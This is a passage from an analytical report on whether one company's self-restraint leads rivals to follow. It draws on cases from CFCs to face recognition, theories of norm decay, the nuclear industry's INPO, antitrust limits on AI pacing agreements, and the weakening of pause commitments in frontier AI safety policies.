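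CVS's main rivals did not follow when it stopped selling cigarettes. A few weeks after the announcement, more than two dozen state attorneys general wrote to Walgreens, Rite Aid and other large chains, urging them to do the same, but Walgreens and Rite Aid kept selling cigarettes. Walgreens raised its minimum age for buyers to 21 in 2019, shortly before Congress raised it nationwide. Massachusetts banned cigarette sales in pharmacies from the end of 2018 and New York did so in 2020, so chains there had to stop. Although CVS had made a large and very visible sacrifice, with support from the press and many officials, most of its direct competitors saw no reason to do the same.

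### Drug makers and executions

For about thirty years, most American executions began with sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic. Hospira, its only American maker, had intended to move production to a plant in Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would be used in executions. Hospira couldn't give one and stopped making the drug in January 2011. States switched to pentobarbital. In July 2011, after a campaign by the British group Reprieve, the drug's Danish producer, Lundbeck, told its distributors to stop supplying prisons that carried out executions. In December the European Union put export controls on such drugs.

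More than twenty American and European companies, one after another, blocked sales of their drugs for use in executions before Pfizer did. Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, blocked such sales of seven drugs in May 2016. Press reports called it the last open-market source of approved drugs for executions, so the most famous refusal in this industry came at the end of the cascade.

Hospira had to abandon a product, but most of the other companies that refused to supply executions kept selling the same medicines to hospitals and changed only their contracts with distributors. Prisons bought tiny quantities, while a company named in reports of a botched execution could lose the goodwill of doctors and investors. Drug makers had almost nothing to gain by continuing to supply prisons, so each refusal made the next one easier and left the remaining suppliers more exposed.

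The customers were governments, and they found other ways to carry out executions. Texas and other states bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order and don't need federal approval for each product. Several states made their suppliers' names secret, which removed the publicity that had pressured the large companies. Some tried other drugs, such as the sedative midazolam, and Arizona and Texas tried to import thiopental from India, but federal officials seized it. Utah brought back the firing squad as a fallback in 2015, and Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in 2024. Executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, though courts, juries and prosecutors were also turning against the death penalty in those years. The number rose to more than 40 in 2025.

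For the makers of approved drugs, *r* was clearly negative, because when some stopped supplying drugs for executions, others did too. The refusals probably delayed executions and somewhat reduced their number, and they pushed states towards less tested and less open methods. A developer that counts only its existing rivals when it estimates the effect of a refusal would miss new suppliers like those that entered after the drug makers refused.

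### IBM and face recognition

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. He opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Two days later, Amazon suspended police use of its system, Rekognition, for a year to give Congress time to pass a law. The next day, Microsoft said that it did not sell face recognition to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed the technology.

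Three of the largest technology companies had acted within four days, but they may all have been responding to the same pressures. Protests against the police filled American cities, and civil liberties groups had campaigned against Amazon's sales since 2018. Researchers had also shown that commercial systems made far more mistakes on the faces of dark-skinned women than on those of light-skinned men. Still, the order and speed of the companies' decisions suggest that IBM's letter at least affected the timing, because it left the other two as the obvious next targets for journalists.

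The three companies gave up different things. IBM left the facial recognition market, where it was not a leading supplier. Microsoft promised to continue not selling the technology to police. Amazon had police customers, although few were publicly known, and its promise was the most limited, covering only police and lasting one year.

Congress passed no law, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its temporary suspension indefinitely. Microsoft tightened its rules in 2022 and withdrew tools that were supposed to detect emotions. IBM's promise was narrower than it had sounded. In 2023 it won a contract worth more than £50 million to build a biometrics platform for the British Home Office that would include face matching for the police. IBM said this was not general-purpose face recognition.

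American police forces could still buy facial recognition. Specialised companies such as Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them, kept selling it and depended on the customers that the large companies had turned away. Some cities had banned police use before IBM's letter, beginning with San Francisco in 2019, and more did so afterwards. Outside those cities, the large companies' refusal to sell had more effect on who supplied the police than on what the police could do.

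### The cases side by side

| Case | What the first mover gave up | Its position | Who followed | What replaced it | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | $600 million a year in sales, with no end date | Largest producer, about a quarter of world supply | Two of four US rivals within five months; large European producers by 1992 | Dearer chemicals, often from the same companies; other methods | Treaty to halve output before; full phase-out after |
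| Motorola, mine parts, 1996 | Knowing sales of parts, a tiny share of income | One of 47 known US suppliers | 18 more by the end of 1997, then one by 2000 | Nothing, since the Pentagon had stopped buying | No US ban on production by 2000 |
| CVS, cigarettes, 2014 | About $2 billion a year in sales | Second-largest US pharmacy chain | Neither main rival | Other shops, in part | A few city bans before; two state bans after |
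| Drug makers, executions, 2011–16 | Tiny sales to prisons; Hospira dropped a whole drug | Hospira was the only US maker of thiopental | More than 20 companies in five years | Compounding pharmacies, other drugs, other methods | EU export controls during; state secrecy laws protected new suppliers |
| IBM, face recognition, 2020 | A minor business line | Not a leading supplier | Amazon and Microsoft within three days | Specialised companies | Some city bans before and after; no federal law |

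The leader's size explains little about whether others followed. CVS was as prominent in its industry as DuPont, but its closest rivals did not follow it. IBM was a small supplier of face recognition, and two stronger suppliers followed it within the week. Among the landmine firms, the largest contractor refused to stop, and Motorola, one of many parts suppliers, led because the public knew its name. Heal and Kunreuther's smallest tipping set, the actors with the largest effect on everyone else's payoff, would have been a poor guide to who started these changes.

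The cost to followers predicts imitation much better than the cost to the first mover. A drug company lost almost nothing by refusing to sell to prisons, a capacitor maker lost almost nothing by refusing to sell to Alliant, and Microsoft lost nothing. Allied-Signal and Pennwalt were leaving a business that governments had already agreed by treaty to cut back. Walgreens would have lost valuable cigarette sales, and by continuing to sell it stood to gain some of the customers CVS had turned away. These cases contradict the theory of the costly signal in one respect. CVS made the largest sacrifice of any company not facing a treaty but had the fewest imitators, perhaps because everyone already knew that cigarettes kill and so learned nothing new from its decision.

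A company can stop making a product more easily if it has something else to sell, as DuPont had with its new chemicals and the drug makers had with their ordinary business. But customers who can buy a substitute may undo the company's restraint, as prisons and police forces did. Substitution worked out well with CFCs because customers turned to chemicals that were less harmful to the ozone layer. Easy substitution is harmful when the customer's alternative is the same product from a more careless supplier.

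Campaigns appear in nearly every case. They worked best when they named individual companies and could reach someone those companies depended on, such as the Norwegian government or a drug maker's investors. But the landmine campaign had named every firm that held out, and of the 27 that Human Rights Watch wrote to again in 2000, only one had changed its position. CVS seems to have stopped selling tobacco mainly for its own strategic reasons, and later pressure from attorneys general didn't move its rivals.

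The prospect of a law explains DuPont's decision well, but the other companies' decisions less well. Amazon and Microsoft both said they were waiting for a law, and their restraint lasted even though none came. Law did affect whether the product remained available. Governments bound all the CFC producers in their countries, and the chemicals largely disappeared despite some smuggling. In the other cases, the leading companies withdrew, but determined customers could still find a supplier.

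The explanation that fits best is therefore that companies followed when doing so cost them little, and that the product disappeared only where the law applied to the companies that had not followed. This is discouraging for an AI developer, because its rivals expect their largest profits from the systems it would be asking them not to build. A refusal aimed at a narrow use, such as selling to one kind of customer, looks much more like the cases in which other companies followed.

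### How far five cases can go

Five cases are too few to tell the five explanations apart. In the landmine and execution cases, refusing cost little and the campaigns were strong, so either might explain the outcome. The argument about cost would be seriously weakened by even one case in which rivals copied an expensive refusal with no law in place or expected.

The cases are also famous, and people remember refusals that others followed. The retailers in the two tobacco studies stopped selling cigarettes before CVS did, but some of their own customers never noticed, and no one would put them in a list like this one. A list drawn from memory will therefore overstate how often others follow. It must also miss some successes, because if every company in an industry quietly declined to develop something, there would be no product and nothing to report. A fairer test would count what every company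 facing the same choice did. Human Rights Watch's list comes closest to this, and in that case adoption stalled at fewer than half of the companies.

Hindsight also distorts the record. By the time Maxwell and Briscoe interviewed DuPont officials, the phase-out had succeeded and the company had made it the chief example of its new environmental policy. One DuPont executive told Congress that nobody had mentioned money during the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe don't dispute his account of that week, but they point out that DuPont had worked out the commercial side two years earlier.

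None of these products had as much potential as frontier AI. CFCs were a mature business with falling margins, landmine parts and execution drugs were tiny businesses, and CVS kept more than 98% of its revenue. Nobody in these industries thought the next version of the product might transform the economy or decide which country led the world. A developer that declined to build its next model would give up its main source of future income, and its rivals would have much more to lose by following than Walgreens had.

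## What makes a norm last or fade

Restraint can weaken after it has spread. IBM had narrowed its promise on face recognition within three years, and Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven. Norm decay is the weakening or disappearance of a norm that a group had already adopted. Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle ends with internalization, so other political scientists have tried to explain how norms decay. Most of their cases are about war and human rights, and they disagree about the causes.

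### Four theories of norm decay

Panke and Petersohn (2012) argue in *Why Some Norms Disappear?* that norms disappear when violations go unpunished. After one state breaks a norm and gets away with it, others do the same, and the norm is gone once people stop calling the new behaviour a violation. Their examples include the norms against using mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. In *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), they add that precise norms tend to disappear outright, while vague ones survive with a different meaning. Their theory predicts that a safety norm will fall soon after a rival breaks it without losing customers, staff or contracts.

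Ryder McKeown puts more weight on open argument. In *Norm regress* (2007), he studied the American use of torture after the attacks of September 2001. He treats members of the Bush administration as "revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary tool of the War on Terror until many Americans accepted it. He predicted that further torture by liberal states could cause a worldwide crisis for the norm against torture. If the same holds for companies, a norm is in most danger when a prominent member of the group, perhaps the one that championed it, argues that circumstances have changed.

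Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), objects that McKeown relied on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other governments mattered more. She also points out that if openly claiming a right to break a norm does more damage than breaking it and denying it, campaigners may harm their cause by forcing a government to state its policy. Similarly, critics who demand to know whether an AI developer would ever pause may get a clear no, which the developer's rivals can then cite. Contrary to McKeown's prediction, Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff later found in *Contestation from Within* (2024) that the American challenge to the torture ban did not spread.

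In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Alan Bloomfield (2015) argues that antipreneurs, the organised opponents of a new norm, have large and underrated advantages where existing practice is entrenched. A new restraint should therefore meet the strongest resistance early. If it survives long enough to become normal practice, its supporters should gain those advantages.

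In the fourth theory, from *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that a norm weakens when people dispute whether it should bind anyone at all, especially if the dispute never stops. But people can dispute how a norm applies without weakening it. The argument over whether the responsibility to protect covered Myanmar's cyclone made the doctrine clearer, because it established that natural disasters aren't covered unless the government itself causes mass harm.

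Whaling is their example of the second kind. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. American law let the president punish countries that undermined the decision by banning their seafood and cutting their fishing rights in American waters. The threat worked on Japan and the Soviet Union, and by the end of the 1980s nobody was whaling commercially. But in 1988 the United States stopped giving foreign fleets any fishing rights, so it could no longer threaten to take them away. The whaling countries gradually moved from arguing about details to rejecting the ban itself. Norway resumed in 1993, and Japan left the commission and resumed in 2019.

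Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the theory on more cases. In the recent cases, challengers began to reject a norm itself when they thought the institutions behind it were unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. A safety norm that looks like the leading developers' own rulebook would be vulnerable to being rejected as unfair.

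*Why norms rarely die* disputes most claims that particular norms have died, including the norms on torture and mercenaries. It argues that norms seldom disappear, though compliance rises and falls and states carve out exceptions. This is less reassuring for a small industry, because one violator among five developers is a fifth of the group, while a norm shared by nearly two hundred states can survive one powerful violator.

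### What held up the nuclear operators' norm

The American nuclear industry has kept a demanding safety norm for decades. In December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the country's reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect each other's plants. Joseph Rees described its first fifteen years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would turn the public and the regulator against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor operator to contribute to the compensation after a very costly accident.

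Four supports helped to turn that belief into conduct:

- *Outsiders can check compliance.* INPO sends a team, including staff on loan from other operators, to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching people work. If rivals can see that a company is keeping its word, they don't need to break theirs for fear of being the only one still complying.
- *Someone punishes breaches.* INPO grades each plant and shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, so a laggard loses face in front of its peers. Punishment interrupts the sequence that Panke and Petersohn describe, in which one unpunished breach invites the next.
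- *Buyers or insurers demand it.* The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account in its prices. A company then has a financial reason to comply even if its managers don't believe in the norm.
- *Law fixes it.* The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut it down. Law binds companies that never agreed to the norm, and a company can't repeal it on its own.

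Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much peer pressure depended on the regulator. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut it down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the management in a letter to the owner, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked once the plant was closed, but probably wouldn't have been enough by itself.

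INPO's record does not prove that self-regulation made reactors safer. Safety improved greatly in the 1980s, but the regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time, and every operator had joined INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential to encourage candour, so the public has to trust it. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, a problem that both INPO and the regulator had missed.

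AI developers have much less holding up their norms:

| Support | Nuclear operators | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Regular inspection by INPO and the regulator | Embedded evaluators promised by Anthropic and OpenAI, without full access so far |
| Punishment | Grades shown to peers; fines and shutdowns | Criticism, and some penalties under state law |
| Buyers or insurers | Insurer requires INPO membership | No comparable condition; the Pentagon punished a restraint |
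| Law | Federal licence for every reactor | Some state laws; no federal licence |
| Shared harm from one accident | Strong, and partly written into law | Disputed |

State law is the most developed of these. Tam explains in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would add compulsory audits and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has passed. The state laws mostly require companies to describe and report their practices. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own framework even if that framework allowed it to build almost anything, a weakness the Responsible Care certificate shared.

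The companies' proposals differ most on punishment. In November 2026 Amodei suggested that a regulator should be able to block the release of a model it considers too dangerous. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass people. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Altman and Brockman did not say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

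Shared harm is the support for a norm that AI developers would find hardest to copy. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear regulator temporarily stopped issuing new licences, which hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. Amodei asks every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face breach had happened to it, but no rule penalizes one developer for another's accident. A developer may even gain customers when a rival has an accident. Reactor operators could share their mistakes partly because most had a regional monopoly and didn't compete for customers.

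### When agreeing to slow down is illegal

Four of the five supports in that table require companies to act together or governments to act for them, and joint action by competitors raises a legal problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides by itself to build less has made no agreement, but Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that if several developers agree to do so, a court could see competitors restricting output or slowing innovation. The law firm adds that the statute protecting joint research offers only partial protection.

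Good motives may not protect an agreement among competitors. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Agreements to hold back technology also have a bad history. In 1969 the government settled a case accusing the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

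This creates a trade-off for the conditional pledge. It solves the problem of who goes first, but it is by design an agreement among competitors. A lone first mover is much safer legally but may have no followers. A company that publicly says it will pause if its rivals do is somewhere in between, since a hostile lawyer could call the offer an invitation to collude. OpenAI's charter has a similar problem. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's permission, but assisting a rival would require an agreement.

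Worry about antitrust law also discourages milder cooperation. Employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers are a main reason the developers don't work together more, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and security, meaning conduct they would agree not to challenge.

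Developers have asked for more legal freedom to cooperate. Anthropic had already called for guidance when Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried to put an exemption into law.

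Officials were mostly unreceptive to calls for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, because the two together would protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, didn't think OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed a waiver to talk about safety. Stanley Woodward, who oversees competition cases at the Justice Department, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who once held that job, argued that the law doesn't forbid genuine work on safety and security. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

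The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different things. In 2014 the agencies said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, and the sceptics reasonably infer that developers can share safety findings. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is probably lawful already. Pacing, however, requires agreements such as one not to train a larger model before next summer, and their legality is uncertain.

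No antitrust exemption had passed by November 2026, and whether one was needed remained unsettled. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) lists a new lawsuit accusing leading developers of coordinating to slow AI progress. Even a weak case could make companies' lawyers more cautious.

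Competitors have two safer routes. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, much as Canada's chemical producers did with their competition authority. They can also lobby together for a law, which American courts protect as petitioning the government. If Congress set the pace, as Amodei now proposes, developers would be obeying a statute and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

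### Companies outside the group

Even a lawful, well-observed norm would cover only the companies that cared about it. Peer pressure works on firms that want their peers' approval, and a start-up founded to build what the others won't has little reason to want it. After drug makers refused to supply drugs for executions, compounding pharmacies supplied them instead, and the large companies' withdrawal from face recognition helped Clearview. In nuclear power, by contrast, a new company needs a licence before it can run a reactor, so it can't enter the industry by ignoring the norm.

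Open-weight developers pose a different problem because they can break a norm permanently. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it if the industry's expectations change, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, can't revoke access or update the safeguards. Amodei has made this argument, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that supporters of open models see this as a strength because no single company controls who uses them.

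These outsiders also have a reason to reject the norm itself, the kind of dispute Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider dangerous. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has said that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". A norm that smaller companies helped write would be easier to defend against this charge, though agreement would take longer.

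Chinese developers answer to a different government and mostly recruit from a different pool of engineers, so Anthropic's praise or criticism matters little to them. Amodei's pacing plan leaves them to a third step, negotiation between governments, and he accepts that verifying compliance would be hard. Outsiders can still move towards a norm they haven't accepted. By 2015, according to Bloomfield, the United States, China, Russia and India had stayed out of the landmine treaty but largely followed its rules, especially by not selling mines. They gave up little by doing so, whereas a Chinese company that matched an American pause would give up its chance to catch up.

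### Google's promise on weapons

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that Google stop, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that listed four kinds of AI the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

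The promise had a cost at first. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some required certifications. Microsoft and Amazon publicly defended working with the military the same month, and Palantir took over work on Maven. None of Google's main cloud rivals followed it, much as neither of CVS's main rivals followed CVS.

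Limits on military use were common for a while, though, among companies that built large AI models. OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses, and Meta's licence had a similar ban. OpenAI removed that wording in January 2024. In November Meta opened its models to American defence agencies and contractors, and Anthropic announced that it would supply Claude to them through Palantir. Google deleted its list of four applications it would not pursue on 4 February 2025, after its rivals had made these changes. Senior Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that there was now a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

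Human rights groups criticised the change, as did some employees on internal message boards, but there was no protest on the scale of 2018. Employees had been the promise's main defenders, and their position had weakened. Google had cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Amodei's hope that recruits will spread good practice also depends on employees' bargaining power, which shrinks when companies are laying people off.

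Google faced almost no visible penalty for dropping the promise. Alphabet, its parent company, lost about 7% of its market value the next day, but it had just reported disappointing cloud sales and a large rise in planned spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Google might have won its contract even if it had kept the promise, since it had been selling cloud services to the Pentagon since 2022.

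McKeown's theory fits this case best. Google's executives described AI as a contest between democracies and their rivals, which made refusing to help the military look irresponsible, rather than saying that the promise had been a mistake. Panke and Petersohn are right that unpunished departures came first, since OpenAI and Meta had already lifted their bans without losing much. Their claim about precision also holds up fairly well. Google could reinterpret the vaguer parts of its promise for years, treating cloud services for armed forces as outside the ban, but its flat statement that it would not pursue weapons was easier to delete than to reinterpret.

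Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory explains this case less well. Employees and managers argued for years about whether particular contracts broke the principles, and the theory predicts that such arguments would clarify the promise and keep it alive. But management decided both what the promise meant and whether to keep it, so employees had no say in its survival even when they won an argument about its meaning. Bloomfield's theory explains why the promise never spread to the cloud companies, where selling to armed forces was the established practice and the Pentagon had the money and patience to resist change.

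Google's promise had none of the four supports. Google judged its own compliance, and the outside ethics council it announced in March 2019 ended just over a week later because of a dispute about its members. Breaking the promise carried no penalty, the largest buyer wanted the opposite, and no law required Google to keep it. The promise still lasted more than six years, mostly while Google's employees were in a strong position and its rivals hadn't yet given it an excuse to break it.

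## Frontier safety policies: how they spread and how the promise to pause weakened

Google's rivals in cloud computing never copied its promise on weapons, but frontier safety policies have spread much further. In these documents, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. The earliest policies also promised to stop development if the safeguards weren't ready, which was the most demanding promise that leading developers had put in writing. By 2026 nearly all the large Western developers had a policy, but the promise to stop had become much weaker.

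### From one policy to twelve

The idea of frontier safety policies came from METR, which evaluates AI models. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he helped METR develop and pitch the idea in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

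A few days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a policy of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

| Date | Companies with a published policy |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 |
| December 2023 | 2 |
| May 2024 | 3 |
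| End of 2024 | 5 |
| March 2025 | 12 |
| December 2025 | 12 |

The number of frontier safety policies more than doubled during 2025, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states, but the increase came around the Paris deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in March, and the December edition listed the same number, so the policies stopped spreading for at least nine months.

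The twelve companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All had signed the Seoul commitments, and eight other signatories had not fully kept them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's policy covered AI that runs on its devices. Twelve is still the latest full count. In mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework at Zhipu, now called Z.ai, or at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, and it recommended that Mistral publish one.

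Legislators have since made the practice compulsory for some companies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and review them every year, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for non-compliance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which Brookings estimates to be five to eight companies. The five that Brookings names, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, already had policies. So far the law has mainly added penalties to a practice that the companies it covers had adopted, and it has done little to bring in new ones.

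### How much of this Anthropic caused

Anthropic (2026) claims that its policy encouraged others to adopt similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

The texts are alike. All three companies name a dangerous capability, test for it, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers help to people with "basic technical backgrounds", and OpenAI's covers help to anyone with a "basic relevant technical background". But those phrases come from versions in force in 2025, after each company had plenty of time to read the other's policy. METR had also been promoting the same design to the industry, so some of these companies may have been responding more to METR than to Anthropic.

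The dates suggest that governments influenced most adopters more than Anthropic's example did. Four companies followed Anthropic in the first fifteen months, and seven more did in the next three, as the deadline they had accepted in Seoul arrived. But the companies in Seoul committed to something that three leading developers were already doing. Governments would have found it harder to get this promise from sixteen companies if nobody had shown that a developer could publish such a policy and stay in business. Anthropic probably influenced the industry much as DuPont did with CFCs, through governments that then put pressure on everyone else.

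The expectation of legislation explains less of the first wave of policies, because California did not pass SB 53 until the autumn of 2025, but it explains later changes better. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The voluntary policies also gave legislators a model. According to the United States Studies Centre, Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support and warned against a patchwork of state laws.

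There is the least evidence for pressure from staff, since nobody has linked a particular company's policy to its employees' demands.

Anthropic therefore probably brought the first few policies forward by some months and helped settle their format, while the Seoul deadline accounts for most of the other policies. Without Anthropic, METR might well have found another company to go first, though perhaps not one that its rivals watched so closely.

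The format also spread more completely than the substance. METR checked which of nine common elements each company had included:

| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Defined capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

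Cohere's policy focuses more on insecure code and discriminatory outputs than on catastrophes. xAI's policy describes procedures the company "may utilize". Responsible Care weakened in a similar way as it spread.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's first policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

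The promise to pause had an exception from the start. METR's original post on such policies, which Karnofsky reproduces, suggested that a company might keep going if others were racing ahead and it had exhausted every other remedy. It would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, shows how Anthropic's exception grew. OpenAI added an exception in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025.

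| Version | What the company promised | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | To pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Not to train or release models without adequate safeguards | Another developer passing a danger threshold, or being about to, without equivalent safeguards |
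| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not to release a model at its "High" level, or go on developing one at "Critical", without sufficient safeguards | Another developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | To delay if it has a significant lead, or if its competitors have all contained the risk and it has not | Losing the lead, or a competitor that has not contained the risk |

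Under the conditions OpenAI attached to its exception, it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce publicly that it was relaxing a requirement, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Having to announce the exception makes it harder to use quietly, but the trigger is broad. In 2023 Anthropic's exception covered a bad actor on the verge of causing a disaster. By 2025 both companies' exceptions covered an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards.

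The 2026 version also reversed the starting point. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and lower it if competitors did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if competitors do more or if Anthropic is clearly ahead.

In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic's first policy described a company with a threshold close to zero. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company without a lead holds back only if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show it has contained the catastrophic risk. Among the six imaginary developers, F never joins, so a company with this condition would never have to join either. If all the leading developers copied the clause, each would wait for all the others to act first.

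The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead is more useful, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint. Anthropic promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Carlsmith would call this burning a lead. The promise is designed so that Anthropic can't lose first place by keeping it, and the delay lasts at most as long as the lead does.

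Two further conditions make the clause hard to trigger. It covers only models that can replace, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development and AI. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Developers keep their best models private for weeks or months, and Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether a competitor is close. When it doesn't know, the policy doesn't require it to wait.

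Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, even if its policy doesn't require a pause. Any company has that freedom without writing it down. Competitors learn from the clarification that Anthropic might pause, which has some value, but they can't hold Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed the July version as the latest in mid-November.

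### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the stronger form of the replaceability argument. The company also gave reasons that depend less on what competitors do.

Anthropic had expected a model to cross a recognisable line, after which the company would add safeguards and use its test results to persuade governments and other developers to act. In May 2025 it switched on its third level of safeguards because it could no longer show that its models gave little help to people trying to make chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone". A company that paused there would have no convincing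 evidence to show others, and he thinks outsiders would mostly regard the pause as a false alarm.

If he is right, the case for leading by sacrifice is weaker, because a developer in the grey zone knows little more than its followers. Its pause would show that it was worried, but a competitor with the same ambiguous test results could reasonably decide not to worry.

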